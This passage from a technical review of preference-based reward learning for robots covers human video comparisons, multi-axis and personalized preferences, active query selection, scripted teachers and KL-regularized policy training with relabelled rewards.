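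The researchers tested this on fixed recordings of simulated robots. For each set of recordings, they judged 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips themselves. All three reward models in the table learned from the same judgments. A score of 100 means expert performance in the first two rows and a perfect success rate in the last.

| Task group | True reward | Current step only | History, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
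|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Hopper and Walker | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Arm lifting a cube or moving a can | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The model in the third column also had history and did little better in the maze, so history can't be the whole explanation. That model used both an older type of network and equal weights, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered. On the arm tasks, all the reward models came close to the true reward, leaving little room for improvement.

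Hopper also learned a double backflip, which requires counting rotations, from 300 preferences with the same method. A reward based only on the current step failed. Kompatscher and colleagues later taught the double backflip with small reward networks, but used more than three times as many preferences. Basing the reward on the history may therefore reduce the number of preferences needed rather than make the trick possible.

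To wipe the table, the policy needs a memory too, or it can't tell whether to pick up the cloth or put it away. When Kim and colleagues gave the policy some information about the past, its average score in the maze fell from 49 to 38. They suspect the drop was due to the training algorithm, which others had designed and tuned for policies without memory.

Their experiments also show a weakness of scripted teachers, which most robot studies use and which are programmed to follow the summing formula. On Hopper and Walker, the reward model limited to the current step scored 80 with scripted answers but only 62 with human ones. In one maze query, the script ranked a robot lying on its back higher because it was closer to the goal, while the person chose the one still on its feet. Such disagreements were common across the tasks, so success with a scripted teacher is weak evidence that a method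 will work with people.

### What people cannot see or compare

A video shows movement but not force. A cup in a grip almost tight enough to crack it can look the same as one in a gentle grip, and the gripper may hide the contact completely. Christiano and colleagues dropped the torque penalty from their tasks for this reason. Other researchers have asked viewers to judge effort anyway. The *Preference Transformer* study's instructions for Hopper and Walker included low energy use in the goal. *R2S-Eval* (2026), a method for comparing robot policies, lists "Force / Effort Control" among the criteria for people who see only the videos. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), a dataset of robot attempts with expert scores, the experts count visible collisions as evidence of poor execution, but their scores do not certify that a movement is safe. Depending on the camera angle, viewers can also misjudge things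 that are visible, such as whether the gripper is holding an object.

Viewers sometimes notice qualities that the true reward leaves out. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the true total reward shown above each clip. In some comparisons, most volunteers still chose the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring clip looked clumsy or indirect. A study that measures human accuracy against the true reward would count these answers as mistakes.

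Even when everything is visible, two clips may be hard to compare because they show different parts of a task, such as the arm reaching for a cup and the arm lowering the cup to the table. In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare 20-step clips of an expert policy opening a window in simulation. People clearly preferred clips from later in the task. If this preference is strong, comparisons across stages mainly teach the reward model that later stages are better, and teach it little about how to act within each stage. Luan and colleagues show that in the worst case, the number of answers needed grows with the square of the number of stages, but only in proportion to the number of stages if every comparison stays within one stage.

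The window experiment is also hard to explain with the regret account. All the clips came from an expert, so their regret should have been close to zero, and people should have been almost indifferent between early and late ones. The question may have influenced their choices, as they had to pick the clip that was more beneficial for achieving the objective. People probably mix judgements of progress and skill, in proportions that depend on what the researcher asks.

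Despite these problems, people often agree about robot videos. In *R2S-Eval*, three annotators compared 200 pairs of videos in each of two settings. All three chose the same video for 78.5% of the pairs in one setting and 80.0% in the other, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. On average, two annotators agreed about 86% of the time. In *Eval-Actions*, ten experts scored videos from 1 to 10, and the correlation between each expert's ranking and the consensus of the others averaged 0.91.

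The labellers who judged text for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. This doesn't show that movement is easier to judge than text, because a third of the *R2S-Eval* pairs set a success against a failure, which is usually an easy choice, while InstructGPT's labellers often had to rank several fluent answers to the same prompt. Agreement also doesn't rule out errors that all the viewers share, such as failing to notice excessive grip force.

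### Comparing speed, care and hygiene separately

Suppose a robot has to move a slice of toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another it uses a spatula but drops the toast. Neither attempt is clearly better overall, and different people, or the same person on different days, may choose differently. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Stanford, June 2026), people name the qualities that matter, such as speed or carefulness, watch two full attempts, and choose the better one on each of these *axes* rather than overall.

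The reward model is a pretrained vision-language model with four billion parameters. It reads the camera images together with a question such as "What is the score for speed?" and returns a number. For one pair of attempts, the loss is

$$-\sum_k \log \sigma\big( r(\tau_k^{+} \mid l_k) - r(\tau_k^{-} \mid l_k) \big)$$

Here $l_k$ is the text naming axis $k$, $\tau_k^{+}$ is the attempt the person preferred on that axis, and $\tau_k^{-}$ is the other. This is the usual loss, summed over the axes. The researchers discard ties. In the toast example, the loss raises the spatula attempt's score on hygiene and the gripper attempt's score on plating, so neither answer cancels the other. Because the axis is text, the model can treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same request. The model also adds up scores that each depend on all the images so far, so its rewards can depend on history.

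They could have averaged the axes into one reward and trained the policy to maximise it. Instead, they train the policy to imitate every recorded attempt, good or bad, with its scores written into the instruction. The loss for one attempt is

$$-\sum_t \log \pi\big(a_t \mid s_t,\; l_1, r(\tau \mid l_1),\; \ldots,\; l_K, r(\tau \mid l_K)\big)$$

In this way, the policy learns what both hygienic but slow attempts and fast but careless ones look like. To use it, an engineer enters the scores they want. The researchers rescale the scores on each axis to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a requested score of 2 means well above average. They start from π0.5, an openly available VLA. In the iterative version, the new policy makes more attempts, people compare them, and training repeats.

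The researchers ran four tasks on a real Franka arm:

- **Setting a table** with two plates, a cup and cutlery, which tests whether the arm completes a long task carefully and in the right arrangement.
- **Plating toast**, preferably with the spatula.
- **Folding shorts** in three folds, quickly and with the edges aligned.
- **Putting a cube into one of three bowls**, where the requested scores tell the arm which bowl to use.

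Each method had 20 attempts per task. One comparison method, called single preferences, used the same kind of policy training but collected only judgments of which attempt was better overall. Another imitated the original demonstrations and any later successful attempts.

| Success rate (%) | Preferences by axis | Single preferences, more pairs | Imitating demonstrations and successes |
|---|---|---|---|
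| Setting a table | 94 | 77 | 65 |
| Plating toast | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| Folding shorts | 55 | 30 | 25 |
| Cube into the right bowl | 81 | 19 | 29 |
| Average | 75 | 34 | 37 |

The new method's average is 38 points above that of the next best method. For single preferences, shown in the middle column, people compared many more pairs to make up for giving only one label per pair. On the toast task, for example, they compared 1,492 pairs, versus 295 for the new method. The number of labels therefore can't explain the new method's gain over single preferences.

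The cube task makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is for ordinary work. It tests whether a user can steer the policy by changing the requested scores, and a user can't indicate which bowl they want with a single overall score. Without the cube task, the lead over the next best method is still large, at 33 points. With 20 attempts, the uncertainty on a single task is about 10 points either way for most of the results, so the lead on folding shorts is less certain than the average lead.

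There is good evidence for comparing along several axes, but less for letting people name the axes themselves. The researchers fixed the axes in advance for three of the four tasks. People wrote their own only on the toast task, where they produced 41 different labels, which the researchers grouped into six topics.

People gave labels about 1.85 times as fast as they did with single preferences, because someone who has watched two videos can answer several questions about them. Each pair still takes longer in total. At five axes per pair, the average on the toast task, that rate implies that a pair takes about 2.7 times as long as a single overall choice.

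In simulation, single preferences came much closer to the new method on one task. The robot had to put bread and a can into the right containers, in the right order and without dropping them. The new method succeeded 84% of the time and single preferences 79%, a difference within the margin of error. Methods that learned from success labels stayed below 20% because the recordings contained few complete successes.

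The gap was wider on a task where the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg. The recordings showed fast placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. The policy trained with a separate score for each axis combined the speed of the left-hand placements with the right-hand target. It took about 253 steps to place the nut, compared with 392 for the policy trained on single preferences. An overall score cannot specify speed and peg separately. These simulations used small networks with a fixed output for each axis and no language, so they test separate scores but not free descriptions.

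The researchers name three limits. Collecting human comparisons costs more than using methods that need no supervision. Whoever uses the policy has to choose suitable scores to request. The policy also accepts scores only on the axes used in training, even though people's concerns change as the robot improves. When the robot folded shorts, people first noted whether each fold happened and later cared about wrinkles and alignment.

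### One user, a group or everyone

Splitting a judgement into axes doesn't settle how much each one should count. One person may want the cup delivered quickly while another wants no risk of a spill, and both may answer consistently. Their disagreement then reflects what each wants, while inconsistency in one person's answers is more likely to be noise. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of personal preferences about what a robot should do, separates the two by asking the same person the same question again.

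Robot researchers can often fit a reward to a single user, because one person can provide all the comparisons needed. Language-model developers need far more comparisons and usually combine many raters' choices into one reward model. This suits a product that must give everyone acceptable answers, but it can hide minority views and gives a small group of paid raters a large influence. Following one person's preferences matters more when a robot feeds that person or supports their legs.

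One person's standards can also change during training. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used recordings of 50 people who continuously rated learning agents from −1 to 1 while watching them live. People may at first reward an agent for exploring, but later expect it to head for the goal. The same behaviour then gets a high rating early and a low one later, so a network trained to predict the ratings has no consistent target.

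Ji and Chen therefore turned the ratings into comparisons. They assumed that a person's standard stays roughly constant for five seconds, or ten ratings in their data. They compared every pair of rated moments within that window, which gives 45 pairs per window, and treated the moment with the higher rating as preferred. Ratings that differed by less than 5% of the scale counted as a tie. They then fit a reward model for each person with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Moments a few seconds apart tend to belong to the same stage of the task, so the method reduces that problem too.

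Ji and Chen combined the 50 people's feedback by having each person's reward model vote on every pair, then training a final model on the share of votes. When the feedback was good, comparisons from one person worked better than raw ratings. The voting version also worked well when the feedback was not good, and in the harder tasks it beat training on a detailed reward written by experts. The tasks were simulated bowling, treasure finding and hide-and-seek, and everyone wanted the agent to succeed. Voting can cancel out lapses of attention in such tasks, but it would also override a minority that wanted something else.

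*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) takes a middle course by grouping similar users. It gives the example of powered leg exoskeletons, which need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for medical use in the United States. Validating a separate policy for each wearer would be very expensive, while validating a handful might be manageable.

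In PREC, each user marks clips as good or bad instead of comparing them. A network first learns to represent movements from everyone's clips, without using the marks. The program then assigns each user to whichever of a few reward models best fits their marks, refits each model mainly to its own users, and repeats these two steps. Each refit also gives a small weight to the other users' marks, so a model with few users doesn't overfit. Each final reward model is used to train one policy.

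The researchers tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 scripted users, who placed different weights on qualities such as posture, energy use and regular steps. Each user marked only 50 or 100 clips. With three or five groups, PREC satisfied users more than a single shared policy did, both on average and among the least satisfied 30%. It also beat training a separate reward model for each user, because there were too few marks to fit one reliably. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the marks. But no real people took part, and every scripted user's taste was a mixture of the same three qualities. Real preferences may not fall into groups so neatly, and a user with several hundred answers might do better with a personal model.

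Users who can put a preference into words could also just tell the robot. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 312 simulated tasks with 37 preferences, such as avoiding the stove, picking up a mug by its handle or protecting the table surface. The strongest of six VLAs, π0.5, completed 97.6% of tasks when no preference was stated. When the instruction included a preference about motion, it still completed 97.5% but largely ignored the preference, with a satisfaction score of only 24.4%. The benchmark gives each successful attempt 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for following the preference, so π0.5 would get the same score if every success earned ¼.

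Training on demonstrations that followed the preferences raised overall satisfaction from 38% to 82%, but satisfaction was only 28% in room layouts that were not in the training data. After learning two preferences separately, the model completed the task and satisfied both in only 25% of attempts. When a preference contradicted the task, the model failed at both in more than a third of attempts. The benchmark covers only preferences that a user can state in a sentence and a program can check, so it leaves out much of what people recognise in a movement but struggle to describe.

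## Which comparisons to ask for, and how many

When people can recognise what they prefer but can't describe it, researchers have to learn the preference from comparisons. Robotics researchers usually collect only a few hundred comparisons per task, while language-model developers have collected tens of thousands or more. A robotics team therefore has more reason to choose carefully which comparisons to ask for.

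### Hundreds of answers or tens of thousands

Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons per task for most of their simulated robots and 900 for the backflip. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 human comparisons from their summarisation project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the dataset contains between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

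Those pairs overlap a lot. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, the pair of A and C adds nothing new. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the pairs, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

Judging two short clips takes seconds, but robot teams don't collect this many comparisons, partly because the answers apply to only one robot and one task. Comparisons of an arm lowering a cup are of little use for teaching it to fold shorts. InstructGPT's reward model, built with about 40 contractors, covered brainstorming, rewriting, question answering and many other tasks, so its cost was spread across all the product's users.

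The other obstacle is that the robot has to produce the clips first. A language model can write nine answers to a prompt in moments, but a robot arm has to carry out each attempt, and early in training there may be no good ones. Some informative clips are also dangerous to record. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) showed people simulated movements because running arbitrary ones on a real arm is unsafe without a filter. A filter would remove the bad behaviour, but a reward model trained only on acceptable behaviour tends to overrate what people would reject.

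### The information in one answer

*Active querying* means choosing each query for how much its answer is likely to reveal. A typical program repeats these steps:

1. Draw a set of candidate reward functions that fit the answers so far.
2. Gather a pool of possible clip pairs.
3. Work out how each candidate would answer each pair.
4. Show the person the pair whose answer should narrow down the candidates most.
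5. Lower the probability of the candidates that predicted the wrong answer.

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely candidates and the person never makes a mistake. If half the candidates rank clip A higher and half rank clip B higher, either answer eliminates 512 of them and so carries 1 *bit* of information, the most that a choice between two options can carry. Halving 1,024 ten times leaves one candidate, so finding the right one takes at least 10 answers.

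If 90% of the candidates favour A, the person will probably choose A too, which eliminates only a tenth of them. There is a 10% chance of the answer B, which would eliminate nine tenths. The average information is

$$-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

At that rate, the search would take about 21 answers instead of 10. Random queries are often even more lopsided. If one clip shows the arm holding the cup and the other shows the cup on the floor, nearly all the remaining candidates already agree on the answer.

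### Rewards with a handful of weights

A small number of answers is enough only if there isn't much to learn. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, reduced the problem by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, quantities that an engineer chooses in advance and a computer can calculate for any trajectory $\tau$:

$$R(\tau) = w_1 \phi_1(\tau) + w_2 \phi_2(\tau) + \cdots + w_k \phi_k(\tau)$$

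Their test problem was simulated driving. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) gives one such list, with seven features: closeness to the lane's centre, closeness to the road's edge, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, use of the right-hand lane and reversing. With these features, learning a driving style means finding seven weights, while even a small reward network has thousands.

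Suppose an arm carries a cup and the only features are speed and steadiness. Carry A scores 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for steadiness, and carry B scores 0.4 for both. A has the higher reward if $0.8w_1 + 0.2w_2 > 0.4w_1 + 0.4w_2$, which simplifies to $w_2 < 2w_1$. If a person prefers A, that answer is evidence against every reward in which steadiness counts more than twice as much as speed. Because people make mistakes, the program lowers the probability of those rewards instead of ruling them out.

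Each answer cuts the space of possible weights in two. Sadigh and colleagues chose the query expected to remove the most volume, a rule called *volume removal*. Their program constructed pairs of trajectories that the car could physically follow, so its queries weren't limited to recorded clips. In the driving simulation, this approach found the desired reward faster than methods that chose queries without considering how informative they would be or did not construct new trajectories. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) notes that they also ran a study with people, who ended up with similar reward functions.

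The method can only learn preferences about the features the engineer includes. If the engineer leaves out how far the cup tilts, no number of answers can teach the robot to keep it upright. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* makes this criticism and tries to learn the features from comparisons as well.

Volume removal can also pick queries that are too hard for people. Suppose the program gives each clip in a pair a 50% chance of being chosen. This may be because half the candidates are 95% sure of A and the other half are 95% sure of B. It may also be because every candidate considers the clips equally good, in which case the person will answer more or less at random. Volume removal rates both pairs equally. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proposes choosing by *information gain* instead:

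$$\text{gain} = H(\bar{p}) - \text{average of } H(p_i), \quad H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance of A according to candidate $i$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over all candidates. The first term measures the program's uncertainty about the answer, and the second measures the person's own uncertainty, which would remain even if the program knew exactly what they wanted. The gain is $1 - 0.29 = 0.71$ bits for the pair that divides the candidates and $1 - 1 = 0$ for the pair of equally good clips.

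The search is also small when a controller already works and only a few of its settings need tuning. For example, a powered leg exoskeleton can walk in many ways, and the wearer can feel which is comfortable even if nobody can write a formula for comfort. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2020), Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues had people try different gaits and say which they preferred. The wearers could also suggest changes, such as a longer step.

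The algorithm estimated how much the wearer would like each gait, assuming that similar gaits feel similar, so each answer also informed its estimates for gaits the person hadn't tried. To choose the next gait, it drew one plausible version of these estimates at random and picked the gait that scored best in it, so it mostly tried promising gaits but sometimes tested uncertain ones. The study tuned one or two settings at a time, and a follow-up tuned six.

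Ten values for each of six settings would give a million possible gaits, so finding the best one would take at least 20 error-free answers, though finding one nearly as good can take fewer. A few dozen trials are therefore realistic for one wearer, and the method doesn't need to train a new policy from scratch.

### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

A robot can start with better candidates if a person first demonstrates the task. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) combines demonstrations with comparisons because good demonstrations are hard to get and learning a reward with many dimensions from comparisons alone is slow. But demonstrations can also mislead. Someone guiding an arm with a mug of coffee past a laptop may concentrate on the laptop and forget to keep the mug away from a person nearby.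 The program then learns that distance to people doesn't matter, and must use its first queries to correct this.

Merker and colleagues used an earlier method to sort the features into those the person taught well, those they taught poorly and those irrelevant to the task. The program keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Nearly all its uncertainty then concerns the poorly taught features, so the ordinary information-gain rule chooses pairs that differ in those features, such as two carrying motions that pass the person at different distances.

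In simulation, a seven-jointed arm carried a utensil past a stove or a coffee cup past a laptop. The researchers tested 20 combinations of poorly taught features. On average, the new method recovered 13.0% more reward than standard active querying after 5 queries and 11.3% more after 10. The largest gain was 30.8%, after 4 queries, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

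The program can also show the person where its uncertainty lies and ask them to focus on that. In the simulations, this often helped at first but could hurt later. If a person looks only at the distance to people, their answers don't show how much that distance matters compared with the distance to the laptop.

Twelve people then tested both ideas on the coffee task, answering ten queries for each of two neglected features. The improved starting point and the explanations each led to significantly better rewards, and their combined effect was greater than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made the queries easier to answer, but participants did not significantly prefer having them, and one was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others. The researchers gave the program the correct list of neglected features, so the human study did not test what happens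 when the program identifies the wrong ones.

### Uncertainty in neural networks

A neural network has too many weights for a program to compare every plausible combination of their values. The usual substitute is an ensemble like the one from 2017, whose few networks serve as the candidates. Choosing queries by how much these networks disagree gave mixed results even then.

Later results are mixed too. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared several rules for choosing pairs on a simulated four-legged robot, with a budget of 2,000 scripted answers. Choosing by ensemble disagreement beat random choice, and so did choosing pairs for which a single network's prediction was uncertain. Choosing pairs to cover as many different behaviours as possible was no better than random and took longer to compute. The benefits of such design choices varied between tasks. Asking twice or half as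 many questions at the start, with the same total, made little difference on most tasks.

One reason for the mixed record is that the networks in an ensemble can become too similar. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) trained several policies, each on the rewards from a different member of an ensemble. The rewards looked very similar, and the policies' paths overlapped heavily. On simulated walking tasks, this method did about as well as using a single reward model and ignoring uncertainty. If all the networks make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so the program gets no signal to ask about it.

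Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track uncertainty within one network. They first train it briefly on eight answered queries and record how its weights change. They then find the 200 directions that capture most of this change and let the weights move only along them. The extended Kalman filter, a standard tracking algorithm, estimates how far the weights should move along these directions and how uncertain that estimate is, and updates both after every answer. The program can use these to draw as many candidate reward functions as it needs without training a separate network for each.

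With 60 further queries on each of 12 simulated tasks, the method predicted unseen scripted answers better than an ensemble of five networks and trained about five times as fast. A more thorough sampling method predicted about as well but took over 40 times as long. Most of the new method's benefit came from fitting the answers better. Choosing queries by information gain rather than at random helped it only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant, but the ensemble did gain significantly. Policies trained on the different methods' reward models performed about equally well, despite the differences in prediction accuracy.

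Zhou and Biyik also tried labels crowdsourced from real people for an earlier project. None of the methods predicted these well, and none did better with active querying than with random queries. The researchers suspect that the labellers wanted different things, while their method assumes one set of preferences. That is less of a problem for a robot with one user, but this test doesn't show that the method works for one user.

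The results on real robot data were better. Zhou and Biyik used recordings of five physical arms doing tasks such as putting a block in a bowl. On the three tasks with enough data, the new method and the slow sampling method predicted preferences best. The preference labels were based on whether each attempt succeeded, and a successful attempt was always preferred to a failed one. The test shows that the method can handle real robot movements, but it didn't use human judgements of how well the robot moved.

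Driss and colleagues instead changed the behaviour that people compare. In PB², three policies learn at once from the same reward model. One only maximises the learned reward. The other two also get a bonus when a separate network can identify which policy is acting from the robot's state, but only while they earn at least 90% of the first policy's reward. The policies therefore find different ways of doing what people seem to want, and the program asks people to compare clips from different policies.

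This helped in a simulated maze with 20 scripted answers, where PB² scored 146 on average and the next best method scored 111. But with only 8 answers, PB² scored 19, the lowest of the five methods. These averages come from five runs each and vary widely, so they are weak evidence for any particular number of answers.

PB² has a clearer advantage when the teacher can't distinguish similar clips. On a simulated walking task, the scripted teacher answered at random whenever the true rewards of two clips were within 10% of each other. PB² scored about 750, compared with about 400 for a method that takes its queries from the current policy. With a perfect teacher, the two methods did about equally well. Clips that look clearly different are probably easier for people to judge too, but the study didn't include any human teachers.

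### Training on answers nobody gave

A robot produces far more clips than people can judge, and *pseudo-labelling* is a way to train on the rest. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the current reward model to predict which clip a person would choose in pairs that nobody has judged. If the predicted probability for one clip is very high, SURF adds the pair to the training data with that answer, and otherwise leaves it out. SURF also creates extra training examples by cutting shorter pieces out of judged clips and keeping the original answer, on the assumption that removing a few frames rarely changes which clip is better.

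On simulated walking and arm tasks, SURF needed fewer answers than the method it built on. The pseudo-labels help the model apply what it has already learned to a wider range of movements, but they add no new information about what the person wants. If the model is confidently wrong, pseudo-labelling reinforces the error, so the person still has to answer the queries on which the model is unsure or mistaken.

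Reusing answers from earlier tasks adds information. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), Hejna and Sadigh first train a reward model on comparisons from many related tasks. They use *meta-learning*, which here means finding starting weights that a few training steps can adapt to a new task. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons of a robot arm opening drawers and pressing buttons may need only a few more answers to learn to reward the arm for reaching for a window handle.

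On MetaWorld's simulated arm tasks, this reduced the number of new answers needed by a factor of 20, and the researchers also used it on a real Franka arm. The saving depends on having data and answers from similar tasks. In simulation, a program can generate those answers from known rewards. Language reward models get a comparable advantage by starting from a pretrained language model. A vision-language model can also reduce human effort by answering some of the queries.

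### Scripted teachers and real people

Most of these numbers come from scripted teachers, because testing many algorithms with real people would take too long. A perfect scripted teacher always notices which clip has the higher true reward, even if the difference is tiny. B-Pref therefore includes five imperfect ones, each with a single fault:

| Scripted teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Noisy | Chooses at random using the Bradley-Terry probability, so most errors occur on close pairs |
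| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer one time in ten |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if neither clip is good enough |
| Tying | Calls a close pair a tie |
| Short-sighted | Gives later steps more weight, so a step ten before the end counts about a third as much as the last |

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods with these teachers on two walking tasks and two arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well when the answers were correct, including when the teacher skipped queries or declared ties. On the four-legged robot, skips and ties led to better results than forcing the perfect teacher to choose every time. An interface for real people should therefore probably let them skip a query or declare a tie.

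Wrong answers did more damage, and both methods often performed poorly with the noisy and mistaken teachers. In theory, occasional mistakes do limited harm. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, an otherwise ideal query gives 0.53 bits instead of 1, so finding one of 1,024 candidates takes at least 19 answers instead of 10. But the wrong answers aren't marked, and the usual loss changes the network most when an answer is far from its prediction. Training the network towards less certain labels did not help in Lee and colleagues' experiments. *RIME* (2024), which presents a method for detecting and handling wrong labels, used B-Pref's teachers in its tests.

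Active querying could suffer more from human error than random querying does, because the pairs that a program finds hard to rank are often hard for people too. On the four-legged robot, the teacher that allowed ties declared more of them when the program chose uncertain pairs, yet the robot still learned better than with random pairs. That teacher recognised every close pair and reported it as a tie. A person who has to choose may guess, and the program would treat the guess as a real preference.

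People also make different kinds of errors from scripted teachers. B-Pref's mistaken teacher errs independently each time, so its mistakes gradually cancel out as it gives more answers. But if every viewer overlooks a robot's tight grip, more answers only make the reward model more confident in the wrong reward. So good results with B-Pref's imperfect teachers don't rule out a gap between scripted and human answers like the one in the *Preference Transformer* study.

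Merker and colleagues' study is better evidence that targeted queries work with people, but the participants didn't have to decide what they wanted. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table and away from the laptop and the person, and showed them three good examples before they answered any queries.

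## Training the policy while the reward model changes

Once people have answered some queries, reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize the reward predicted by a model fitted to their answers. A language model is already fluent at this point, and its reward model is often fixed. A robot controller trained from scratch can't do the task yet, and its reward model changes whenever people answer more queries.

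### A policy that already works

Language-model developers start RLHF with a trained model and keep a frozen copy of it, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The algorithm then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward for the policy's answers $y$ to prompts $x$. The second is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over those answers. It is zero if the two policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalised.

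This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the results add up to 1. Substituting this definition into the objective for one prompt gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

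Suppose a model can give only three summaries of a post, with the rewards and reference probabilities below. The last three columns show the best policy for different values of $\beta$.

| Summary | Reward | Reference | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 | 70% | 45% | 21% | 2% |
| Decent | 1 | 29% | 50% | 63% | 34% |
| Excellent | 2 | 1% | 5% | 16% | 64% |

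With real text, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, and there are far too many to add up. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) avoids the problem by replacing the reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's answers that score lower. Quantiles spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores were, so $Z$ has the same known value for every prompt. The more common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, never calculate $Z$. These on-policy methods sample answers from the current policy, score them and make the better ones more likely.

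All of this assumes that the reference policy already produces sensible answers some of the time. In the example, the excellent summary started at 1%, and a moderate reward was enough to make it common. Suppose an untrained arm, moving at random, sets down a full cup once in a billion attempts. To make that happen half the time, successful attempts would need a reward about $21\beta$ higher than the rest, since $e^{21}$ is roughly a billion. The penalty would then have almost no influence, and training still could not make successes more likely until one had occurred. Large pretrained robot models can serve as a reference policy, but a small controller trained from scratch has no useful reference policy.

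Physics complicates the formula too. A policy can make a firm grip more likely, but it can't make a slippery glaze less slippery, so it can't freely choose the probabilities of whole attempts. Instead, the solution applies to one action at a time:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the *value* of action $a$ in state $s$, which is the expected total future reward, minus future penalties, after the robot takes that action. Robot algorithms usually train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate this value. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for simulated robots, corresponds to using a reference policy that gives every action the same probability. This reference policy keeps the robot trying different actions but provides no information about the task.

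### Exploration before the first query

Comparisons between clips of an untrained robot also provide little useful information. If both clips show it twitching on the floor, a person has little reason to prefer either, and even a careful choice only ranks one kind of twitching above another. In the 2017 robot experiments, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy.

*PEBBLE* (2021), a method by Lee, Smith and Abbeel that many later robot studies build on, has the robot explore without a task before asking people for feedback. During this stage, the robot's reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and one of the nearest states already in its records, so its reward is highest when it reaches positions unlike any it has been in before. When people start giving feedback, the clips they see differ in more obvious ways, and the policy has had some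 practice at controlling the body.

Other researchers begin with a rough guess at the task. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a language model answers the queries, the first clips come from an agent trained on an arbitrary stand-in reward. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, instead label every step in recordings of poor behaviour with the lowest possible reward and train the reward model on these labels before anyone answers a query. People then don't have to use their answers to teach it that such behaviour is bad. This assumes that the recordings contain little good behaviour, because the reward model learns to give that a low score too.

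### Old experience, new rewards

On-policy methods like the one from 2017 can learn only from what the current policy does, so they discard their data after each update. This is wasteful for a robot. PEBBLE uses SAC, which is off-policy, so it stores every *transition* and trains on it many times. A transition records what the robot observed, what it did, what it observed next and what reward it received.

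The state, action and next state in a stored transition stay correct because they record what physically happened, but the reward is the reward model's estimate at the time. When people's new answers change the reward model, the old estimates would otherwise stay in memory and the critic would keep training on them. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward for every stored transition each time the reward model changes. This takes some computing time but no new robot movement.

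Suppose an arm holds the cup just above the table, and the action "keep holding" leaves it in the same position. Early on, the reward model gives this 0.8 per step because the cup is close to where it should be. People then prefer clips in which the arm puts the cup down, and the reward for holding falls to 0.2. The critic trains towards a target made of the stored reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

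$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q(\text{next state, next action})$$

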